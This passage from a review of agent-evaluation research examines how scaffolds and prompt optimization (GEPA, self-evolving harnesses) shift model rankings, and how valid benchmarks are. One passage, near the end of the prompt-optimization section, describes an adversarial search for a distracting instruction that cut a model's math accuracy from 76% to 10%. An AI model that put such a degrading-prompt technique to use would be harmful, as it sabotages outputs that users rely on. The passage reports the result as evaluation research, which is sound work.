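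*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites three very large gaps between scaffolds in HAL's results for SWE-bench Verified Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for this kind of task, and 34% in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort solved 23 tasks (46%) in SWE-Agent and 6 (12%) in the generalist. The gap for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was nearly 48 points.

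These differences are probably not due to chance. Even if every task were a coin flip, the difference between two runs of 50 tasks would have a standard deviation of only 5 tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each solved 17 fewer in one scaffold than in the other. But Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 by 22 points in both scaffolds, so the choice of scaffold didn't change which of the two was better at fixing bugs.

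A scaffold distorts a ranking when it helps some models more than others. This seems to have happened on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, which operates the browser through automation software, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Kapoor and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost nine times as much as GPT-5 in SeeAct ($1,577 against $171), for scores two points apart. Because both the model and the scaffold differ, this comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the scaffold.

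### How to separate the model from the scaffold

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how much scaffolds distort rankings on 22 benchmarks, nine of them HAL's. They used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that separates the possible reasons why two scores differ. The HAL data they used had grown to 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds, with each effort setting counted as a separate model.

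The method divides the variation in passes and failures as follows. The last column assumes that every model is tested on the same tasks in the same scaffolds.

| Source of variation | Example | Can it distort the order of models? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model is better on average | No, this is what the ranking should show |
| Task | One task is hard for every model | No |
| Scaffold | One scaffold helps every model equally | No |
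| Task and scaffold | A scaffold makes certain tasks easier for every model | No |
| Model and task | A model is unusually good at certain tasks | Yes |
| Model and scaffold | A scaffold suits one model better than another | Yes |
| Residual | Luck, and quirks of one model on one task in one scaffold | Yes |

The equal drop for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 would count as a scaffold effect, and the split between Claude and OpenAI models on Online Mind2Web would be an interaction between model and scaffold.

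The reliability of a ranking of models is then the share of the relevant variation that comes from the models themselves. With V for variance, T for the number of tasks and S for the number of scaffolds:

reliability = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model and task)/T + V(model and scaffold)/S + V(residual)/(T × S)]

A value near 1 means the order would probably hold for a new set of similar tasks and scaffolds. A value near 0 means the order mostly reflects the particular tasks and scaffolds used. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms in the brackets, but only adding scaffolds can shrink the third.

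Suppose that the model variance is 1, the model-and-task variance is 1 and the model-and-scaffold variance is 0.5. The residual is 3.29, a constant that comes from the standard statistical model for pass-or-fail results. With 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds:

1 ÷ (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100) = 1 ÷ 1.303 ≈ 0.77

An unlimited supply of tasks would raise this only to 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80. Going from 2 scaffolds to 4, with the same 50 tasks, would raise it to about 0.86. For a leaderboard with a single scaffold, it would be 0.63, and adding tasks could never raise it above 0.67.

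The same test results can rank whole systems much more reliably. For a buyer choosing a combination of model and scaffold, how well the two fit together is part of the signal instead of the noise. Suppose that scaffolds also have a variance of 0.5, and the task-and-scaffold variance is 1. The signal is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, the noise is (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50 ≈ 0.11, and the reliability is about 0.95.

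### Reliable for systems, often unreliable for models

HAL's real figures follow this pattern. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, across its nine benchmarks, reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise model-ranking reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, adding more would raise it from 0.148 to 0.153.

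They also define inter-scaffold reliability, modelled on the way psychologists check whether two examiners agree. It measures how well two sets of model scores agree when the same models run the same tasks in two randomly chosen scaffolds. In the invented example above, it would be about 0.64. On HAL, it ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

With a single scaffold, this measure and the reliability of the model ranking are nearly equal by construction. On Online Mind2Web they are 0.151 and 0.148, so the published reliability figures appear to be for model rankings from one scaffold. If so, averaging each model's results over two scaffolds would raise the reliability on Online Mind2Web to only about 0.26.

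These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and many models ran in only one. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to fairly good. The interval for CORE-Bench Hard, 0.631 to 0.947, is entirely higher, which is decent evidence that benchmarks differ in how much the scaffold changes the order of the models.

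The scaffold can matter even when agreement is high. CORE-Bench Hard has the highest agreement of the nine benchmarks, but according to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site, Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher on it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, than in the specialist scaffold HAL had been using.

Like rewording a prompt, switching scaffolds can change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many it solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model.

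Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks can make a ranking more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project that reliability would rise from about 0.44 on one benchmark to 0.75 across all nine, because advantages peculiar to one benchmark average out. This helps anyone who wants to know which model is the best agent in general, but it does little for someone who needs an agent for websites, since the Online Mind2Web ranking stays as unreliable as before.

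Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from HAL's data using a different method. The ranking of models stayed mostly the same across scaffolds on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, but changed substantially on most of the other benchmarks. They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after accounting for the benchmark and the cost of the run. The adjustment for cost makes this harder to interpret. Better models tend to be more expensive, so removing the effect of cost probably also removes part of the models' effect.

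### Three experiments in which the scaffold mattered less

The best opposing evidence comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of a well-known coding benchmark. They ran three open-weight models (models anyone can download) in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit.

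| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the model explained only 2.7%. Single pass-or-fail results depend mostly on the task, which explained 32%, and on variation from run to run, which accounts for most of the remaining 65%. Scaffolds affect the ranking of models through the interaction between model and scaffold, which explained 0.4%, compared with the model's 2.7%. Hardy and colleagues' formula gives an inter-scaffold reliability of roughly 0.85 for these shares, about the same as for CORE-Bench Hard. The scales differ, so the match is only approximate, but scaffolds changed the order of models little here.

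Even so, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 in Pi and slightly lower in the other two scaffolds. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Most of the models' 2.7% comes from Inkling, which scored below the other two models in all three scaffolds.

The scaffold had a larger effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill text) per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds.

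In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 36 much longer tasks, which give an agent two to twelve hours to improve a program or a machine-learning model and score the result from 0 to 1. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code three times on each task in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in each model's own scaffold. The models ranked in the same order every time. A model's best score out of three differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, and its average by at most 0.055.

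In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663. This gap of 0.076 was larger than any change the scaffolds produced, so a different scaffold was unlikely to reverse the ranking. The same changes could have reversed the ranking of two models of nearly equal strength. Scaffolds affected average scores more than best scores, which suggests that a good scaffold mainly prevents bad runs.

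In a smaller experiment, Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, mostly within what chance could produce, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

The fortyfold gap is somewhat suspect. According to the paper's figures, Goose, the scaffold that used the fewest tokens, used only about 750 per turn with one of the models. That seems too few, because a scaffold normally has to send the model its instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far on every turn. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a likely contributor. The other two scaffolds had identical pass rates, but one used 36% to 83% more tokens per solved task than the other. That range is a more believable estimate of how much the choice of scaffold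 can affect token use.

### Why do the results differ so much?

Part of the answer must be that some scaffolds work poorly. HAL's generalist scaffold was not designed for fixing bugs, whereas the three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2 were all working coding tools. Some of HAL's specialist set-ups had problems too. On three benchmarks, agents ran into a crashing browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. But a good scaffold can be simple, since mini-swe-agent offers one tool and performed about as well as the more complicated scaffolds.

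Li, Zhou and colleagues found large scaffold effects even with recent models and widely used scaffolds, so bad scaffolds don't fully explain these effects. They tested five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks and added two model makers' own scaffolds, for a total of 66 configurations. One benchmark was a selection of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In Pi, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, and these are the two most contrasting scaffolds of the four. But Claude went from five tasks ahead to 19 behind, and that swing of 24 tasks is too large to attribute to chance.

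Possible causes appear in the logs. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs on two of the benchmarks stalled on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands in Pi, so the missing limit affected it less. Kimi K3 often sent malformed commands, and it did best on all three benchmarks in openJiuwen, a scaffold that tolerates such errors better.

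Differences between scaffolds are also harder to see when scores are high, because a scaffold cannot add much to a model that already solves 97% of the tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were in both experiments. Their scores varied between scaffolds by 0.9 and 1.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and by 11 and 17 points on Terminal-Bench 4, where neither model solved half the tasks. The two experiments used somewhat different scaffolds and effort settings, but both included the Pi scaffold.

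The ceiling cannot fully explain the similar scores, however. Dan and colleagues also picked out 51 especially hard tasks, and GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every scaffold. The kind of task probably matters too. Fixing a bug mostly requires reading files, editing them and running tests, which a model can do from any command line. On a website, the scaffold determines whether the model gets a picture of the page or a description of its contents, and which buttons it can press. This may be why agreement between scaffolds was lowest on Online Mind2Web.

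Noise makes differences in small experiments look larger than they are. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in one scaffold and 0.400 in another, a difference of four tasks. When they repeated a different combination of model and scaffold without changes, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. With so few tasks and one run of each combination, a change in ranking is weak evidence. One scaffold came last for all three models, which is a little more convincing than any single gap.

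Scaffolds therefore seem to matter most on hard tasks where the agent depends on them to observe its environment or recover from mistakes. When current models use reasonably good coding scaffolds to fix bugs, the choice of scaffold usually has little effect on success.

### Should a leaderboard rank models or systems?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that cross-model comparisons of agents on long tasks should count as valid only if they disclose the scaffold. They also argue that differences between scaffolds are often at least as large as differences between leading models. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

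Their claim applies only to models of comparable ability, which makes it easier to satisfy, because a smaller scaffold effect is enough to outweigh a smaller difference between models. They say that an experiment varying both models and scaffolds would count against the claim if it found more variation between models than between scaffolds. SWE-Bench Pro V2 produced that result. But without Inkling, which was clearly weaker, the remaining two models differed by about 0.9 points on average and the three scaffolds by about 0.8, so the experiment provides little evidence about evenly matched models.

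Their theoretical argument goes too far in treating recovery from errors as a property of the scaffold that a better model does not improve. Li, Zhou and colleagues traced 192 errors through their logs and found that the model itself had started the response to 180 of them. The scaffold often determined whether the model received a usable error message, and the model then had to work out what to do about it.

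Few people in this debate object to disclosing the scaffold, which takes almost no effort. But readers learn from it only that two scores came from different scaffolds, not what the scores would have been in the same one. To make scores comparable, Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose either running every model in one named scaffold or testing every model in several. The second option is better but can be very expensive. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

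Vats and Golev recommend ranking systems instead of models, and Dan and colleagues report their results that way. The top three entries in one version of *The Open Agent Leaderboard* all used Claude Opus 4.5, with success rates of 73%, 67% and 66%, and the third cost about half as much per task as the first. A list of models would have combined the three into one entry and hidden the choice a buyer faces among them.

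Still, a company that has already built its own scaffold needs to know which model to put in it, and a table of other people's systems may not help. Hardy and colleagues sensibly argue that leaderboard designers should state whether they are ranking models or whole systems, and calculate the leaderboard's reliability for that purpose. Gundlach and colleagues add that a test of ordinary performance should use the scaffold that people will use, while a test of a model's best performance should try several scaffolds and take the best result.

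Testing each model in its maker's own scaffold does not reliably show the model at its best. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of their three benchmarks and better in OpenHands on the third. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in OpenAI's Codex.

Giving every model the same scaffold can also mislead, because the scaffold may do the work that the test is supposed to measure. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where agents download trade records from an unreliable source and clean them up. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself. On the published leaderboard, a simple script with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for the joint leaders. On one task, seven models submitted identical files. When the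 researchers made the models do the scaffold's steps themselves and checked the records against the correct ones, average scores on that task ranged from 0 to 1.

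## Agents that write their own prompts

People wrote nearly all the scaffolds in these comparisons, but language models now write a growing share of the text that guides them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffolds becoming something that software can edit, search and optimize. If a model can choose its own wording, a person's choice of words may matter less.

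"Writing one's own prompt" can mean several things, though. During a task, an agent may write plans, notes and briefs to helper agents, as the game maker's planner did. Between trials, a program called a prompt optimizer may rewrite the standing instructions in response to failures and then freeze the result. In both cases, someone else has set the goal. An agent with no task has to choose its own goal as well, so there may be no correct outcome to score it against.

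### How an optimizer rewrites a prompt

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe an optimizer that changes a system's prompts but not its model. One of their systems answers questions that require two searches. The original prompt for the second search was one line telling the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version fills most of a page. It tells the model to look for what the first search missed, and gives examples. If the summary covers a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, for instance, the model should search for the region.

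GEPA works as follows:

1. It splits the training tasks into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a validation set, which it uses to compare prompts. It scores the original prompt on the validation set.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the original.
3. It runs the system on a few feedback tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the score and any text from the grader, such as a compiler's error message.
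4. A language model reads this record, works out which instructions led to the failures and writes a new version of the prompt.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same few tasks. If the score improves, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.
6. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its allowance of runs, then returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

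Suppose GEPA is choosing among three prompts in step 2. Prompt A solves validation tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 3 and 4, and prompt C solves only 3. GEPA drops C because A solves the same task and two more. A is best or tied for best on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. An optimizer that always picked A would never build on whatever helped B solve task 4. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA's method raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the top-scoring prompt.

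On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average over six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2, using test questions that the optimizer had not seen.

### The case that prompt sensitivity shrinks

An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same prompt. A researcher chose the wording more or less arbitrarily, and it may suit one model better than the others. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, point out that companies commonly tune the prompt for the model they use. A company choosing between models therefore wants to know how well each one does with a prompt tuned for it.

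The argument is even stronger for text that an agent writes during a task. If an agent writes a good plan on some runs and a bad one on others, its users will get the bad plans too. That variation is part of how the system behaves, so the score should reflect it.

Writing useful text for oneself can also be a real skill. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had agents play the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where the player must discover the rules by experimenting. With a limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 without self-written notes, 59.3 when it could write to its own memory, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and procedures for itself. Some of the tools compared successive frames of a game to detect what had changed.

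Some evidence also suggests that wording matters less once a model reasons before it answers. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven question-answering benchmarks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%, and adding an optimizer raised it only to 66.3%. The only model that reasoned by default, o3-mini, gained the least from better prompts.

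### Does automatic refinement make answers more stable?

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler method, in which a "prompt-refining agent" rewrites the user's request before a model answers it. The agent replaces vague words with technical terms and adds explicit instructions about steps and format. The researchers used 2,000 samples for each kind of task, and a language model graded the answers out of 100.

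| Task | Average score, before → after | Standard deviation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 |
| Math calculation | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Health questions | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

The spread fell on every task. Results were similar for ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap, whose standard deviation fell 40.7% for code. But average quality also fell for creative writing and health questions, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the added constraints ruled out some of the better answers.

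Part of the stability comes from changing the request. In the paper's example, "Write a python function to sort a list" becomes an instruction to implement QuickSort, handle empty lists and return a new list. Python's built-in sorting function would best serve most people who make the original request, but the refined prompt rules it out. Answers to a narrower request vary less, so it is unclear how much of the improvement reflects lower sensitivity to wording.

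### Do rankings change when every model gets its own prompt?

Sadjoli and colleagues optimized prompts separately for five models on eight datasets, five of them from the software company SAP's own business tasks. They compared the model rankings before and after optimization with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order, 0 if as many pairs switch as stay, and −1 if the ranking reverses. Tau averaged 0.23, so on average only about six of the ten pairs kept their order. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place.

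Sadjoli and colleagues ran the optimizer only once per model, so nobody knows how much the rankings would change between runs. When models score close together, chance can reorder them. The models are also anonymous and date from 2024.

Aali and colleagues found that the models' rankings changed on five of their seven benchmarks. Some of these changes, but not all, are small enough to be noise. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, o3-mini scored 34% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21% with the standard prompt. When each model had its best prompt, o3-mini scored 34.7% and Claude 35.3%. The researchers chose each model's best prompt by its test scores, which inflates every model's score slightly, but too little to explain Claude's 14-point gain.

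A chess benchmark has better controls. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimizers on eight models, normally three times each, and scored the resulting prompts on 559 puzzles not used in the optimization. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from 26.3% to 33.9%, passing GPT-5.6 Luna (31.7%) and Muse Spark (32.7% at its best). Gemini's final lead over Muse Spark could be luck, but it certainly closed a gap of more than five points. Luna and Muse Spark, the two models that reasoned at length before choosing a move, did not improve significantly, which fits Aali and colleagues' finding.

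The optimizers did not always find the wording that suited a model best. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.3% with its own best prompt but 17.6% with one written for Jev, a much weaker system. Flash Lite's best prompt lowered the scores of five of the other seven models.

All three of these studies tested single answers or moves. For agents, the best evidence comes from Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, where four models each rewrote their own scaffold. They all started from the same 49-line program. In each of five rounds, a model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the complete logs and grades, and edited the code that ran it. On held-out tasks, the order of the models was the same before and after:

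| Model | Starting scaffold | Self-written scaffold | Vendor's coding scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% |

Luna's result raises a problem of construct validity. Luna repeatedly cut the amount of conversation its scaffold preserved, from 480,000 characters to 48,000, because it wrongly treated the agent's attempts to recover lost information as pointless repetition. The scaffold eventually deleted customers' requests. The score of 37% is a fair measure of Luna as the author of its own scaffold, but the 55% it scored in OpenAI's Codex is the relevant figure for someone who plans to run it there.

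### People still write the first instruction

Even in Xu's experiment, which aimed to leave as much as possible to the model, a person wrote the starting program and the request to improve it. A person also limited how many lines the model could add per round, after early trials without a limit in which the model filled the scaffold with rules that applied only to individual tasks.

The wording of such human text can still matter a great deal. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at math without changing the task. The prompt they found mixed in facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies the model copied the placeholder from the required answer format instead of giving its answer. Like the 76-point gap for LLaMA-2-13B, this drop came from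 a deliberate search for the worst case.

An agent without a task has little to guide it. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) placed agents in four simulated public-service workplaces, where the work was planning a city budget, hospital wards, a course catalog or waterway monitoring. Each workplace is a folder of records and procedures with some unresolved problems, such as reviews awaiting a decision. Nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and nobody replies. Ten models worked under four standing prompts, ranging from "Do what you want." to an explicit request to summarize the files. The study ran each combination of model, workplace and prompt 15 times, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each.

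Agents read the records in 96.9% of runs under the three open-ended prompts but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. With the explicit request, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half. The measure of output is crude because an empty file counts as much as a detailed report. The agents also had no way to ask a question, so the study recorded inaction even when an agent wrote that it needed an instruction, which happened in about a third of the open-ended runs.

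To check whether wording affected the results, Kozachek and Srivastava reworded two of the open-ended prompts twice each and tested two models, with ten runs for every combination of wording and workplace. Llama-3.1-8B produced something in 30% to 100% of runs across these batches. That range exaggerates the effect of wording, because a model with a true rate of 70% will often land 15 points away from it by chance in a batch of ten. The wordings also differ slightly in meaning, since being free to do anything is not quite the same as having no task.

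A fairer comparison uses two sentences with nearly the same meaning. Llama produced something in 17 of 40 runs after "No task has been assigned to you." and in 32 of 40 after "There is currently no task for you to complete." The second sentence led to more output in all four workplaces, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

Other shifts are harder to interpret. In the city-budget workplace, the share of runs in which Llama produced something rose from 53% with "Do what you want." to between 80% and 100% with the rewordings. But when Kozachek and Srivastava later repeated the original prompt with the same random seeds, Llama produced something in 100% of runs, so the wording may not have caused the rise. The quality of Llama's files stayed constant, and all the files it wrote under the rewordings were boilerplate. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, rarely produced anything under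 most of the wordings.

Both models are small and date from 2024, and most of the other eight are also well behind current systems. The experiment shows that a trivial change in the first sentence can alter what a self-directed agent does, but it's weak evidence about how often this happens with today's agents.

### Self-written text varies between runs

An optimizer may write a different prompt each time it runs. In the chess study, the standard deviation of Flash Lite's accuracy was 0.6 points over three runs with the original prompt and 3.5 points over three prompts written by an optimizer called COPRO. Testing one finished prompt repeatedly would miss most of that variation.

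Xu had GPT-5.6 Sol evolve its scaffold three times from the same starting point. Across the three runs, the average score over five benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, but scores on individual benchmarks had standard deviations of 3 to 5 points. If the benchmark scores varied independently, the average would be expected to have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the close agreement was probably partly luck.

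### Prompts that fit the test

Optimizers adapt to the tasks they are trained on, including the quirks of a particular test. Agrawal and colleagues exploit this deliberately when they use GEPA to write faster code for specialized chips, giving it the same tasks they want solved. This is sensible if only those tasks matter, but the resulting score is a poor guide to performance on new ones.

Wang and colleagues object that earlier work on scaffold evolution reported results on the same benchmarks used for the search. They split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for evolving a scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the evolved scaffolds scored 63.2% on the test, the same as the original. With so few test tasks, a real gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

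Xu did find gains on held-out tasks, including a rise from 67% to 85% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains may come partly from fixing obvious faults in Xu's 49-line starting program, which had no time limit on commands and crashed when a command printed too much text. On five benchmarks not used in the evolution, Sol's average score rose by 12.5 points, but nearly all of this came from BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark on which the starting program kept crashing. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

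Gains seem to shrink as tasks become less like those used to improve the scaffold. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a scaffold using three tasks about optimizing computer systems. The scaffold helped most on those three and somewhat on similar tasks, even with a different model, but showed no clear benefit on unrelated ones. Optimizing for longer can also hurt performance on new tasks. In several runs in *EMHO* (2026), a study of agents that navigate and handle objects, scores on the practice tasks held steady or kept rising while scores on held-out tasks leveled off or fell, although the final scaffolds still beat the originals.

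Held-out tasks of the same kind cannot reveal every form of overfitting. After the prompts made the models better at chess puzzles, Lesort and colleagues also had three of the improved models play short games of chess against a strong engine. They measured how much worse each move was than the engine's choice, and found no significant improvement for any of the three.

### What a fair comparison needs

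Every model should get the same budget for prompt optimization. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings on a leaderboard of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. The same budget could mean the same number of trials or the same amount of money. In the chess study, a thousand calls cost $0.17 with Flash Lite and $1.92 with Luna, so the same amount of money would buy about 11 times as many trials with Flash Lite.

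The comparison should also include the simplest other way to spend the money, which is to try each task several times. With five attempts per task and no access to the grader's tests, Wang and colleagues scored 72.3% on Terminal-Bench by letting the model choose its best attempt. Five rounds of scaffold evolution scored 67.4%, slightly below the original scaffold's 68.2% in one attempt.

The tasks used for tuning have to be separate from the tasks used for scoring. *HarnessCompass* (2026), for example, evolves a scaffold on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tests it on the other 450. The optimizer should also be chosen without using the scoring tasks. If researchers try six optimizers and report whichever did best on the scoring tasks, they have used those tasks for tuning.

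Finally, the repeated runs should include the prompt-writing step. Let W be the variance between prompts that the optimizer writes on different occasions and R the variance between runs of the same prompt. With n separately written prompts and m runs of each, the standard error of the average score is:

standard error = √(W/n + R/(n × m))

For Flash Lite with COPRO, three runs give only rough estimates of 11.6 for W and 0.4 for R. With these values, writing three prompts and testing each once gives a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.4 for writing one prompt and testing it three times. The extra optimization runs cost money, which is probably why Xu repeated the evolution for only one of the four models.

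## What 445 benchmarks claim to measure and what 56 of them show

After prompt optimization, three models in the chess study solved more puzzles but did not play measurably better games. A score can therefore rise without a measurable improvement in the wider skill. Nobody can measure skill at chess or software engineering directly, so any claim that a score reflects the skill needs indirect evidence. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what that evidence should be.

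### Four kinds of evidence

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote up ideas from an American Psychological Association committee that was deciding what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. They imagine a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Students' scores correlate at 0.45 with their fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. But the test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. That explanation becomes unlikely if the scores barely correlate with social class or career aims.

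Psychologists now call the first sort of finding convergent evidence and the second discriminant evidence. Two other kinds matter for benchmarks:

| Evidence | Question | Example from coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover every part of the skill? | A "software engineering" test made up only of bug fixes omits design and code review |
| Convergent | Do tests of the same skill agree? | Models that do well on one bug-fixing test also do well on another |
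| Discriminant | Do tests of different skills disagree? | The best models at fixing bugs are not always the best at history trivia |
| Predictive | Does the score forecast real results? | Project maintainers accept more changes from higher-scoring agents |

The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that these all bear on a single judgment about whether a score supports the interpretation people give it, rather than being separate types of validity.

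Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct itself.

### How benchmark designers define and sample

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how much of this evidence benchmark designers provide. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

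The reviewers treated a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule used together to measure a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the rule is that the answer must match exactly. For each paper, the reviewers recorded how its authors defined the phenomenon, where the questions came from, how scoring worked and what evidence of validity the paper included.

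About 22% of the papers did not define what they measured. Among those that did, 48% used a contested definition, as often happens with terms like "harmlessness". So about 59% of all the papers gave either no definition or a contested one (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.48). People disagree about what is harmless, so using a contested definition is not a mistake in itself, but readers need to know which meaning the designers chose.

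Benchmark designers often used whatever questions were easy to get, which is called convenience sampling. About 12% of the benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27% in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a math competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good score on AIME questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers.

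The results section also reports that 43% of the benchmarks took data from earlier benchmarks and 38% used human exams or other existing sources. The recommendations give 38% as the share that did either, which is probably too low, since the results give 43% for earlier benchmarks alone. Reused questions are more likely to be in a model's training data.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. About 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, but the standard was low, and arguing that the tasks resembled real use could count. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

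These percentages are approximate because reviewers sometimes disagreed. When two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time.

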